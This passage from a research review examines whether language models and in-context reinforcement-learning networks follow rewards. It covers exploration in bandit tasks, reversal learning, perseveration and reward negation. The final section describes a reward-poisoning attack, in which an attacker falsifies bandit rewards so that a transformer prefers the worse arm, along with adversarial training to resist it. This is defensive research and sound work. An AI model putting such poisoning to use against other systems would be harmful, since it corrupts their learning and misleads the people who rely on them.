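Good scores do not guarantee exploration either. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained on bandit tasks had lower regret than the untrained model but more suffix failures. The trained models chose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple strategies for balancing exploration and exploitation consistently beat language models on several interactive tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, often found a local peak early and spent most of its remaining tries nearby.

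The most recent evidence comes from Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, who simulated laboratory campaigns with 60 noisy measurements. In each campaign, a model could test new candidates or repeat measurements of old ones. On their main task, simple scripted strategies spent 24% to 38% of measurements on repeats. The models varied much more:

| Model | Measurements spent on repeats |
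|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |

All five models ended with a worse candidate than the simplest scripted strategy found. But this task had 160,000 possible candidates, most of them unusable, and the models had to name new ones themselves. When Karim and Keon gave the models a list of untried candidates, the three that had repeated candidates most often did so less. A bandit prompt already lists every arm, so these models may explore better in bandit tasks than the table suggests.

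*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well models gather evidence and how well they use it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the model had to name the unusual button. The study compared the model's success rate with an ideal player's and calculated how much of the shortfall came from poorly chosen presses and how much from a poor final answer.

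Longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor answers by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button presses by only 3.0. Models using longer reasoning still lost an average of 2.9 points through their answers and 5.1 through their presses, while people lost 5.8 through answers and 1.5 through presses. The best strategy was to keep pressing the most likely button, so the models' problem here was different from early commitment. Without longer reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost independently of the evidence.

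Models that reason at length are therefore better at interpreting evidence than at collecting it. A live bandit tests both abilities at once, so a model might show no response to reversed rewards there, even if it would respond when the experimenter supplied the record of choices and rewards.

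## Do models switch when the better option becomes the worse one?

Psychologists use a task called reversal learning to test how flexibly people learn. In the version in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* (Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2025), people repeatedly chose between two abstract shapes. One shape won a point 75% of the time and lost a point otherwise, and the other had the opposite odds. About every 15 trials, the odds were swapped without warning. Someone who keeps choosing the shape that used to be better is perseverating.

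Swapping the better and worse arms partway through is a different test from negating the rewards throughout. Negated rewards favour the same arm from beginning to end, whereas after a swap the recent rewards favour a different arm from the earlier ones. Suppose Planet X gave a reward on 40 of its first 50 visits and on 2 of the next 10. X has become a poor choice, yet it has still given a reward on 70% of visits overall. To switch, a model has to give recent visits more weight than earlier ones.

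Reversal learning is also easier because the words keep their ordinary meaning. When Monea and colleagues swapped "correct" and "wrong", the feedback conflicted with an instruction to answer correctly. In reversal learning, a win still means a good outcome, so a model following its instructions should switch when the better option becomes the worse one.

### How long should a switch take?

A learner that follows reward can still take a few trials to switch. Suppose arm A pays 80% of the time and arm B 20%, and they swap after trial 50. If we replace chance outcomes with their averages, a Rescorla–Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a softmax slope of 2.5 has settled on estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 by the swap, so it chooses A 82% of the time. That share falls to 68% one trial after the swap, 56% after two and 45% after three, when the learner begins to prefer B.

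A learner that averages its whole history switches much more slowly. With the same slope, it chooses A about 41 times and B about 9 times before the swap, so each new outcome from A barely changes A's average.

| Learner | Trials after the swap until it prefers B |
|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner, learning rate 0.5 | 3 |
| Rescorla–Wagner, learning rate 0.1 | 15 |
| Average of the whole history | About 40 |

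Doubling the length of the first phase would double the averaging learner's delay but would not affect the other two. An averaging learner that always chose the arm with the higher average might never switch, because A's average would fall towards 20% but would not normally drop below B's.

All of these learners would reverse their preferences if the experimenter negated the rewards from the start. Averaging is close to ideal when payoffs are fixed, so a model that switches slowly may only be treating them as fixed.

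A learner that expects swaps can do better by estimating the probability that one has happened. Suppose it knows each arm's odds of winning and that the arms swap about once every 15 trials. A loss on the favoured arm is four times as likely after a swap as before it. Following a run of wins, one loss raises the probability of a swap to about 27%, and a second loss in a row raises it to about 64%. The learner should therefore stay after a single loss and switch arms after two in a row.

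### Planets that change

Wang and colleagues had found that models rarely left a planet after a loss when payoffs were fixed. The same team then tested changing payoffs in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026). They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in 200 runs of 250 trials for each of two schedules. Each visit to a planet won or lost 100 coins. The prompt included a list of all past visits and a warning that the better planet might change several times.

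The game had three states, in which planet E won 80%, 50% or 20% of the time and planet V won the rest. A state ended when the model had made the target choice in at least 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if it had not. The fixed schedule cycled through the states in that order. In the random schedule, either of the other two states could come next.

The human figures in the table come from 47 people in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023). Perseveration is how many trials in a row the player kept choosing the previous best planet after a change. Regret covers up to 20 trials after each change.

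| Player and schedule | Switches after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek, random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini, fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini, random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
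| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models switched after fewer than 7% of wins. Gemini and GPT-5.2 switched after more than 20% of losses, so they clearly responded to the difference. People responded to losses more strongly. The comparison somewhat favors people, though, because Schaaf and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the better option less than 55% of the time, and nobody filtered the models' runs this way.

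The number of wins is a poor measure of flexibility. A player choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average, about as often as Gemini and GPT-5.2 did in the fixed schedule. One reason is that a state ends early once the player has found the better planet, but lasts the full 16 trials if the player stays on the wrong one.

#### Was DeepSeek ignoring its losses?

DeepSeek rarely switched after a loss, and may have done so no more often than after a win. Its score in the fixed schedule still suggests that it was not indifferent to the sign of the reward. It won only 84 times, while a player who never left one planet would expect roughly 100 to 115 wins, depending on the planet and on how soon the 7-of-10 rule can end a state.

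DeepSeek's regret is also too high for a player who never switched planets. Choosing the worse planet for all 16 trials of a state gives a regret of 960 coins. A player who always chose the same planet would be right in half of the states that have a better planet and wrong in the other half, for an average regret of 480 coins. DeepSeek averaged 812, so it must have chosen the worse planet most of the time.

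A delayed response to the rewards could produce such a consistent mismatch, but ignoring them should not. If DeepSeek took about one state to switch away from a losing planet, it would often reach the better planet just as the odds were changing again. The same delay would line up with the changes less regularly in the random schedule, where DeepSeek did much better. The published averages can't prove this explanation, but the individual choices could show whether DeepSeek's switches followed runs of losses.

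#### Did unpredictable changes make the models more rigid?

Wang and colleagues report that the random schedule increased perseveration but reduced regret, and take this as a sign that rigid behaviour can coexist with good results. A simpler explanation is that their definition of perseveration includes some correct choices. In the random schedule, the game can go from a state where E is better to the 50–50 state and back. E is then both the previous best planet and the current best one, so staying there counts as perseveration.

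In a quarter of the states that have a better planet, the preceding change didn't require a switch. This never happens in the fixed schedule. If the models incurred no regret in those states, Gemini's regret should fall by a quarter, from 403 coins to 303, and GPT-5.2's from 459 to 344. Gemini's actually fell to 317 and GPT-5.2's to 369. Most of the fall in regret, and perhaps much of the rise in perseveration, may therefore come from changes that didn't require a switch.

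### Three fitted causes of rigidity

To explain the models' behaviour, Wang and colleagues fitted learning rules with separate learning rates for wins and losses. They propose three causes of rigidity, some better supported than others.

The first is weak learning from losses, which fits DeepSeek best. In the fixed schedule, its estimated learning rate was 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses. GPT-5.2 had a milder imbalance (0.20 and 0.12), and Gemini had almost none (0.25 and 0.26). Habit could explain part of DeepSeek's imbalance, as it could for the unequal rates that other researchers have fitted to language models.

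A second reason models fail to switch is that they choose too deterministically. Gemini learned from losses as fast as from wins, but its softmax slope was 7.4 in the fixed schedule and 8.5 in the random one, compared with 1.3 for people. A model with such a steep slope rarely tries the other planet, so it gets little evidence that the planet has improved. Wang and colleagues caution that a high slope can also reflect a habit that the fitted rule leaves out.

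The third cause involves the estimate for the planet the model did not choose. In an extended version of the rule, a win on E also lowers the estimate for V, as if V would have lost, and a loss on E raises it. A number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 sets the size of this second update relative to the first. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, $\kappa$ was 0.71 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues argue that this pushes the two estimates apart while E is winning, so the model has more to undo after a swap.

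But the same mechanism also helps to undo the gap, because each loss on E now raises V. Williams and colleagues make this point about people, arguing that updating both options lets a learner adjust faster. A small calculation supports them. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose the estimates have settled at their true averages of 0.6 for E and −0.6 for V. With a learning rate of 0.25, the number of losses in a row before the learner prefers V is:

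| $\kappa$ | Losses needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |

Updating the unchosen planet can slow the learner slightly if it has never tried V. Without such updates, V's estimate would still be its starting value of 0, and two losses would be enough to make the learner switch. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, it would take three.

The fitted values of $\kappa$ don't track rigidity either. DeepSeek in the random schedule and the human players had almost the same $\kappa$ (0.40), although one was the most rigid player and the other the most flexible. The estimates may also be unreliable. When Schaaf and colleagues simulated players with known values of $\kappa$ in this task, the true and recovered values correlated below 0.1 with all three of their fitting methods.

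### A model trained to predict people

Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether it would behave like a person when it made its own choices. They had it choose between two arms that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and swapped the two rates at trial 50 of 100. They ran the task with 32 random seeds.

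On average, Centaur moved away from the first arm only weakly, and its runs varied widely. In some runs, it chose the first arm on every trial after the opening few, even after the swap. In others, it chose each arm about half the time. The original Llama 3.1 70B switched more clearly, so Centaur's further training seems to have made it less responsive to the swap.

Yet Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice of a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner in the same task. Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict choices well but make bad ones itself. If someone switches once in 100 trials, predicting that they will repeat their previous choice is correct 98 times out of 99. A model that acts on this prediction will keep choosing the same option indefinitely. Training on human choices rewards a model for predicting repetition, whether or not the person repeated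 a choice because it had been rewarded.

The Rescorla–Wagner learner had the settings from the calculation above, so its average preference should switch after about three trials. A slightly lower learning rate can't explain the Centaur runs that never switched, because even a learner with a rate of 0.1 would have had plenty of time to switch. Those runs could come from repeating the same choice regardless of reward, or from always choosing the arm with the higher overall average reward, which would still be a response to reward.

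### Reacting to a loss and recognizing a swap

A model can do well in reversal learning with the win-stay-lose-shift rule. In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on two arms with reward probabilities of 80% and 20%, which swapped after trial 20. Most models roughly followed this rule. Five combinations of model and prompt scored below 50 out of 100, and all five failed to adapt to the swap.

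The scores are hard to interpret. They compare how often a model chose an arm with how often that arm gave a reward, so a model that always chose the better arm would lose points for choosing it more than 80% of the time. Random choices scored 56 on average, and 5% of random players scored above 68. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the benchmark overall, scored between 58 and 66 on this task.

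Li and colleagues also ran a version in which one arm always gave a reward, the other never did, and the two swapped every two trials. No model learned the pattern. A model using win-stay-lose-shift picks the wrong arm on the first trial after each swap and the right arm on the second, so it wins half the time, the same as guessing. A model could therefore respond correctly to every outcome and still fail this test, which measures whether it can anticipate a pattern.

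Models also perseverate in sorting tasks when the rule changes. In Li and colleagues' card-sorting test, the models' average accuracy was 80% while the rule was to match shapes. It fell to 44% when the rule changed to colour and 26% when it changed to number, and many models kept matching shapes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* found that most models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the opposite. DeepSeek was the exception among the models, so its rigidity in the planet game may not carry over to other tasks or versions of the model. In bandits with changing payoffs, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models without extended thinking accumulated regret much faster than people.

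A more demanding test is whether a bad result on one word can change a model's response to another. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested this by showing models one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and asking them to answer left or right. Correct answers paid $5 or $25, and wrong answers paid nothing. At unannounced points, the correct answers for all four words reversed. A model that recognizes the change can fail on "baf" and immediately give the new answer for "zir", while one that relearns each word separately must fail once on every word.

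In some sessions, models switched soon after the better option became the worse one. Their accuracy was near 0% on the first trial after the change and about 80% on the second, compared with over 90% for people on the second. The 80% is partly a result of selection, because Zeng and Wang chose these sessions for above-chance accuracy on that second trial. Only 16.2% of sessions with open-weight models qualified before further training, and accuracy on the second trial across all of those models' sessions was 45%. Commercial models qualified more often than open-weight models, and larger open-weight models qualified more often than smaller ones.

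These sessions resemble a reversal of reward signs more closely than an ordinary bandit does. After the first change, a model that recognizes it has to do the opposite of what was rewarded in its record. Later changes are easier to handle because the model can copy the answers that worked the last time the same rule applied.

### Separating old evidence from the reward sign

Success in reversal learning is good evidence that a model responds to reward, because only the outcomes change when the arms swap. But a model that succeeds may not follow rewards that contradict the meaning of its feedback or its knowledge of the task. For example, it might switch planets after a few losses but keep giving correct answers that are marked "wrong".

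Failure to switch is more ambiguous, because a model that stays on the old arm may be ignoring the rewards, repeating itself out of habit or giving too much weight to old rewards. To help tell these explanations apart, Run and Ding (2026) call for reporting the whole performance curve, including the initial drop and the time to recover, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of learning in changing environments. They consider an average score insufficient because a model could earn it by doing well before the change and badly afterwards.

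They also recommend giving the model different versions of its record at the same point after the change. One contains only results from after the change, and another adds the outdated results. The drop in performance when the outdated results are added measures how much they mislead the model. Besides the no-history baseline, they suggest a prompt with only the last few trials, to test whether ignoring older trials would be enough.

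Suppose a model has seen 50 trials before a swap and 10 after it, five with each arm. If it chooses the newly better arm when the prompt contains only the last 10 trials but not when it contains all 60, the trials from before the swap are causing the failure. If it fails with both prompts, it may be unable to use rewards at all, though a longer record after the swap would help rule out bad luck. Wang et al. and Namazova et al. always gave their models the full record, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

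Negating the rewards in the 10-trial record would directly test whether the model responds to their sign. If its preference reverses, but it still stays with the old arm when given all 60 trials with their true rewards, its failure to switch comes from how it weighs old evidence against new.

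## Do networks trained on reward tasks respond to reversed rewards?

Most of the language models in these experiments learned from ordinary text, which doesn't require a model to prefer actions with high numbers beside them. Researchers have also trained networks specifically to improve their choices using a record of past actions and rewards. These networks should be the most likely to reverse their choices when the rewards are reversed, so they are a useful comparison for off-the-shelf language models.

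The teams that built these networks do not appear to have tested them with every reward negated. But for some of the networks, a reversed task is still the kind of task they were built for, so we can work out how they should respond.

### Imitating a learner instead of an expert

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate the whole course of another algorithm's learning:

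1. A conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm learns many tasks separately, each from scratch. A program saves every action and reward, from the first poor attempts to the last good ones.
2. A transformer reads long stretches of these histories and learns to predict the next action.
3. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty record and adds its own actions and rewards as it goes. Its weights no longer change.

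The saved behaviour improves over time, so to predict it well, the transformer has to infer what a learner would do next rather than repeat earlier actions.

For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained a second network only on the actions of algorithms that had finished learning. They tested both networks in a dark room, where an agent has to find an invisible goal, and first gave each network a record of another agent's attempts. The second network performed about as well as the recorded agent, even when that agent had done poorly. The first network, which was trained on learning histories, improved until it was nearly optimal.

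That network must have used the rewards, because it also learned when it started from an empty record, and in this task only the reward shows where the goal is. When given a record of improving behaviour, it could in principle have improved just by continuing the trend.

The network also needed varied training. In a harder version with 6,561 possible tasks, networks trained on 18 or fewer tasks didn't improve on new ones. The best networks had trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks.

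### When unfamiliar arms pay

Laskin and colleagues also ran a bandit test with ten arms and 100 trials. They trained a network to imitate UCB, an algorithm that favours arms it has tried less often. The reward was under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The network did nearly as well as UCB. Another network, trained by trial and error across many tasks, did well only when odd-numbered arms were usually rewarded, and the expert-trained network did poorly in both cases.

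This apparent reversal only changed which arms gave rewards. A reward still marked a good choice, and the experimenters scored the network by the same rewards it received. To succeed, the network had to keep choosing whatever earned rewards, as it had in training. In a negation test, it would receive −1 in place of 1 and have to treat this unfamiliar number as worse than 0.

The test may also have been fairly easy. If only one arm gives a reward, and does so every time, a network that tries the odd-numbered arms first would waste at most five of 100 trials before moving to the even-numbered ones.

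Still, the result shows that rewards overrode the network's learned preference for certain arms. Austin and colleagues found that this often did not happen in OLMo when the arm called "Highest" gave the lowest reward.

### A network that should reverse

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a more direct method. They trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer to name the best action from a record of actions and rewards. They knew the best action because they had created the task.

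The bandit training used five arms with average payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trained network matched the UCB algorithm in live play, including at noise levels absent from its training. In a dark-room task, it earned an average of 61.5 points when given records of random behaviour that had earned 1.1, so it was not just copying the records.

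Lee and colleagues did not reverse the rewards, but the argument about Harris and Slivkins's puzzles also applies to their tasks. Replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ makes the best arm the worst and leaves the average payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the reversed task is as likely to appear in training as the original. A network that performs well on these tasks must therefore reverse its choices when the rewards are reversed.

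The same argument doesn't work for plain negation, which puts the averages between −1 and 0. Even an ideal learner could respond strangely to negated rewards. Suppose its prior puts every average between 0 and 1. It has tried arm A 20 times, with an average reward of 0.2, and arm B once, with a reward of 0.9. The table shows its best estimate of each arm's average payoff.

| Rewards in the record | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Preferred arm |
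|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.2 and 0.9) | 0.20 | 0.72 | B |
| Reflected (0.8 and 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.28 | A |
| Negated (−0.2 and −0.9) | 0.02 | 0.08 | B |

After negation, both arms seem to give lower rewards than the learner assumes is possible, so it attributes the results to chance. Twenty low rewards leave little doubt that A's average is close to 0, but after only one low reward, B's average could still be higher. The learner picks B under both true and negated rewards, so an experimenter might conclude that it ignores the sign. A real network might not behave this way, since negated records are unlike anything in its training data.

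The training records also affect what a network learns. Lee and colleagues trained another version on records that included extra examples of the best action. In such records, an action's frequency is evidence that the action is good, and this version came to resemble an algorithm that favours well-tested arms. Reversing the rewards doesn't change how often each action appears, so this version's choices would probably reverse less completely.

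### What a network learns when every reward is zero

Some of what these networks learn doesn't depend on reward. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a similar transformer to find a hidden reward in a five-by-five grid or a branching maze. The network read a record of exploration, then chose a move from a given location.

As the network read more of the record, it built an internal map in which nearby places had similar representations. Fang and Rajan then set every reward in the record to zero. The map hardly changed in the grid, but in the mazes it matched the true layout noticeably less well by their measure. Its branches were still visible.

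This resembles Monea and colleagues' finding that Llama's accuracy still rose when they removed the feedback from its past answers. But in this test, Fang and Rajan examined the map and not the network's moves. With every reward set to zero, the record no longer includes the goal's location, so a good map wouldn't be enough to find it.

Fang and Rajan's other analyses suggest that the network might not respond to negated rewards as a conventional learner would. In the grid, the network seems to work out where it is and where the goal is, then head towards the goal. They found little sign that it estimates the value of each place and spreads those values outwards from the goal, as algorithms such as Q-learning do. If the network recognizes the goal simply as the place with an unusual reward, it might still go there when the reward is −1.

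In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how much reward a given policy would earn. They found that a transformer can learn to do this by temporal-difference learning, a more conventional method that corrects estimates using prediction errors. If the estimates start at zero, negating every reward negates every estimate. So two networks that have both learned to use rewards might respond differently to negation, with one reversing and the other still heading for the goal.

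### Language models trained on bandits

Researchers have also given language models extra training on bandits. Schmied and colleagues found that this training reduced a small model's tendency to copy common actions. The experiments in *When Greedy Wins* show more clearly how such a model should respond to reversed rewards.

The experimenters trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Supervised training used about 32,000 worked examples of UCB's calculations. The other methods used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for high payoffs, low regret or matching UCB's choice. The prompt gave the number of pulls and the average reward for each of five arms. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model chose the best arm over 300 rounds.

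| Model or algorithm | Best arm chosen |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B without extra training | 63.1% |
| Supervised training on UCB's calculations | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for payoffs | 79.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for low regret | 81.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% |

The models trained on runs of only 50 rounds, but what they learned carried over to runs six times as long, to tasks with ten arms and, less reliably, to other kinds of reward.

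In these tasks, the arms' average payoffs and the noise were both distributed symmetrically around zero, so a negated task is as likely as the original. With negated rewards, the supervised model should choose the arm with the lowest true average payoff about 81% of the time.

Without extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model should reverse its choices, picking the worst arm about 63% of the time, if the prompt gives it averages and the arms have meaningless names. The 3-billion-parameter model chose the best arm 33% of the time without extra training (guessing would give 20%) and 81% of the time after supervised training. Training would therefore make a much bigger difference to how clearly the smaller model reversed.

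#### Trouble with minus signs

A model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 can fail on tasks with negative rewards for reasons unrelated to reward-seeking. When the experimenters gave such a model these tasks after supervised training, it made mistakes in simple sums and often didn't act on the results. In one set of tasks, 78% of its choices were arms other than the one it had scored highest. Choosing at random among the five arms would give 80%, so its calculations had almost no influence on its choices.

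Lowering all the average payoffs by 1 raised this figure to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. UCB would have made the same choices in all three cases, because adding a constant to every arm's average doesn't change how the arms rank. The supervised model trained on rewards centred on zero kept following UCB closely in every environment. A model trained by reinforcement learning to match UCB, with rewards of 0 and 1, also handled negative rewards.

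An experimenter who negated rewards of 0 and 1 could therefore mistake a network's poor arithmetic for indifference to the sign. Reflection would avoid this problem because it only swaps the 0s and 1s.

#### Learning across several games

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a wider range of tasks: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row with the earlier attempts in its prompt, and its training reward was the number of successes. It could therefore use an early attempt to gather information that would help it succeed in later ones.

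They then tested the models on two unfamiliar games, finding a way through a maze and working out a hidden sequence in Mastermind. These are the success rates of the 8-billion-parameter model on its third attempt:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% | 27% |
| Same games, one attempt at a time | 45% | 21% |
| Same games, three attempts in a row | 55% | 59% |

After failing the maze once, the model trained on three consecutive attempts visited an average of 4.7 new locations on its next attempt, compared with 1.6 for the model without extra training. Kwon and colleagues had told Qwen-3.5-9B not to repeat its failures, but this had almost no effect. Training seems to have changed this kind of behaviour more than an instruction did.

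However, a model can detect failure in these games without a numerical reward. In the maze, it can detect that it never reached the goal, and Mastermind gives feedback on each guess. The results show that training can teach a model to use its past attempts, but not that the model would follow a reversed score. An experimenter could test that by giving high scores to the failed attempts and low scores to the successful ones.

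### Why training with rewards of 0 and −1 failed

In the experiments so far, rewards in the prompt guided a network with fixed weights. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead used rewards to change the weights. Their set-up, which they call a bandit, was a single mathematics problem with each possible written answer as an arm. The model never saw the reward in its prompt.

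In the simplest version, the model wrote one answer per round and received a reward of 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Within about 200 rounds, a Llama model with about a billion parameters went from solving its training problem about 10% of the time to solving it every time. Its accuracy on other problems rose from about 2% to 40%.

Hu and colleagues then gave a reward of 0 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Llama and a small Qwen model failed to learn. Their rewards stayed close to −1, so nearly all their answers were wrong, and their accuracy on other problems generally declined.

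This change shifts every reward down by 1, so a right answer still earns one point more than a wrong one. A reversal would instead give 0 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. A model that followed those reversed rewards would also get nearly every answer wrong, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from Hu and colleagues' models. But it would earn close to the maximum reward, whereas their models earned close to the minimum.

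#### The shift makes no difference on average

The training algorithm makes an answer more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. Making the right answer more likely raises its log-odds in proportion to $1 - p$, and making the wrong one less likely raises them in proportion to $p$. With rewards of 1 and 0, only right answers cause a change. With rewards of 0 and −1, only wrong answers do. The average change is the same:

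$$\underbrace{p \times (1-p)}_{\text{rewards 1 and 0}} = \underbrace{(1-p) \times p}_{\text{rewards 0 and −1}}.$$

This equality also holds with more than two answers, but it describes an average over many answers at fixed weights. Hu and colleagues instead changed the weights after every answer.

Each training update makes a particular right answer more likely when rewards are 1 and 0, but a particular wrong answer less likely when they are 0 and −1. Suppressing a wrong answer doesn't show the model what to write instead, and most other texts are also wrong. It can also make the model worse at writing good answers, because the same weights produce all of its answers.

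The two versions also differ once a model gets everything wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model stops changing because every reward is zero, whereas with rewards of 0 and −1, the algorithm keeps suppressing whatever the model writes, which could cause further damage. A penalty for moving away from the original model might limit this, but Hu and colleagues used a very weak one. They did not test which of these features caused the failure.

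#### How a baseline removes the shift

Many training algorithms have the model write several answers and subtract the group's average reward from each. Suppose one answer out of four is right:

| Reward for right and wrong answers | Right answer minus average | Wrong answer minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 and −1 (shifted) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 and 1 (reversed) | −0.75 | 0.25 |

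Subtracting the average reward cancels a constant shift, but reversing the rewards still flips the sign of every difference from the average. Lin and colleagues used an algorithm that does this subtraction, so lowering their training rewards for complete attempts by 1 would have made no difference. Hu and colleagues also tried subtracting the average, but only with rewards of 1 and 0. Repeating that test with 0 and −1 would show whether the missing baseline was responsible.

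Their result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to negative rewards in its prompt. When Austin and colleagues made every reward in the prompt negative without changing the order, language models generally explored more but did not break down in this way.

### The closest test to negated rewards

Of existing studies, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) comes closest to reversing a trained network's rewards at test time. It used the Decision-Pretrained Transformer in bandit tasks where an attacker falsified the reward in a fraction of rounds by adding an amount that depended on the arm. The attacker learned which amounts would most reduce the network's true reward, with a penalty for making them too large.

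Such an attack can make the worse arm look better. Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and the attacker changes the rewards in 40% of rounds. To reverse the arms' apparent order, the attacker has to shift those rewards by more than 1.5 in favour of the worse arm, because 40% of 1.5 is 0.6, the true difference between the arms. Unlike full negation, the attack leaves the other 60% of rewards intact, so the network can still find the better arm if it learns which rewards are unreliable.

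Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a version of the network against attackers so that it would learn to find the truly better arm despite false rewards. Under attack, it did significantly better than standard bandit algorithms, including some designed to withstand false rewards. If this version kept choosing the truly better arm after a reversal, the cause might be this training rather than a failure to learn from reward.

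The original network would therefore be a better comparison for off-the-shelf language models. An experimenter could give both the same records with true, reflected and negated rewards. The network should reverse its choices under reflection. If it didn't, the records might be too short or too noisy to reveal a reversal. If the network reversed its choices and the language model did not, the records could not be the reason the language model failed to reverse.
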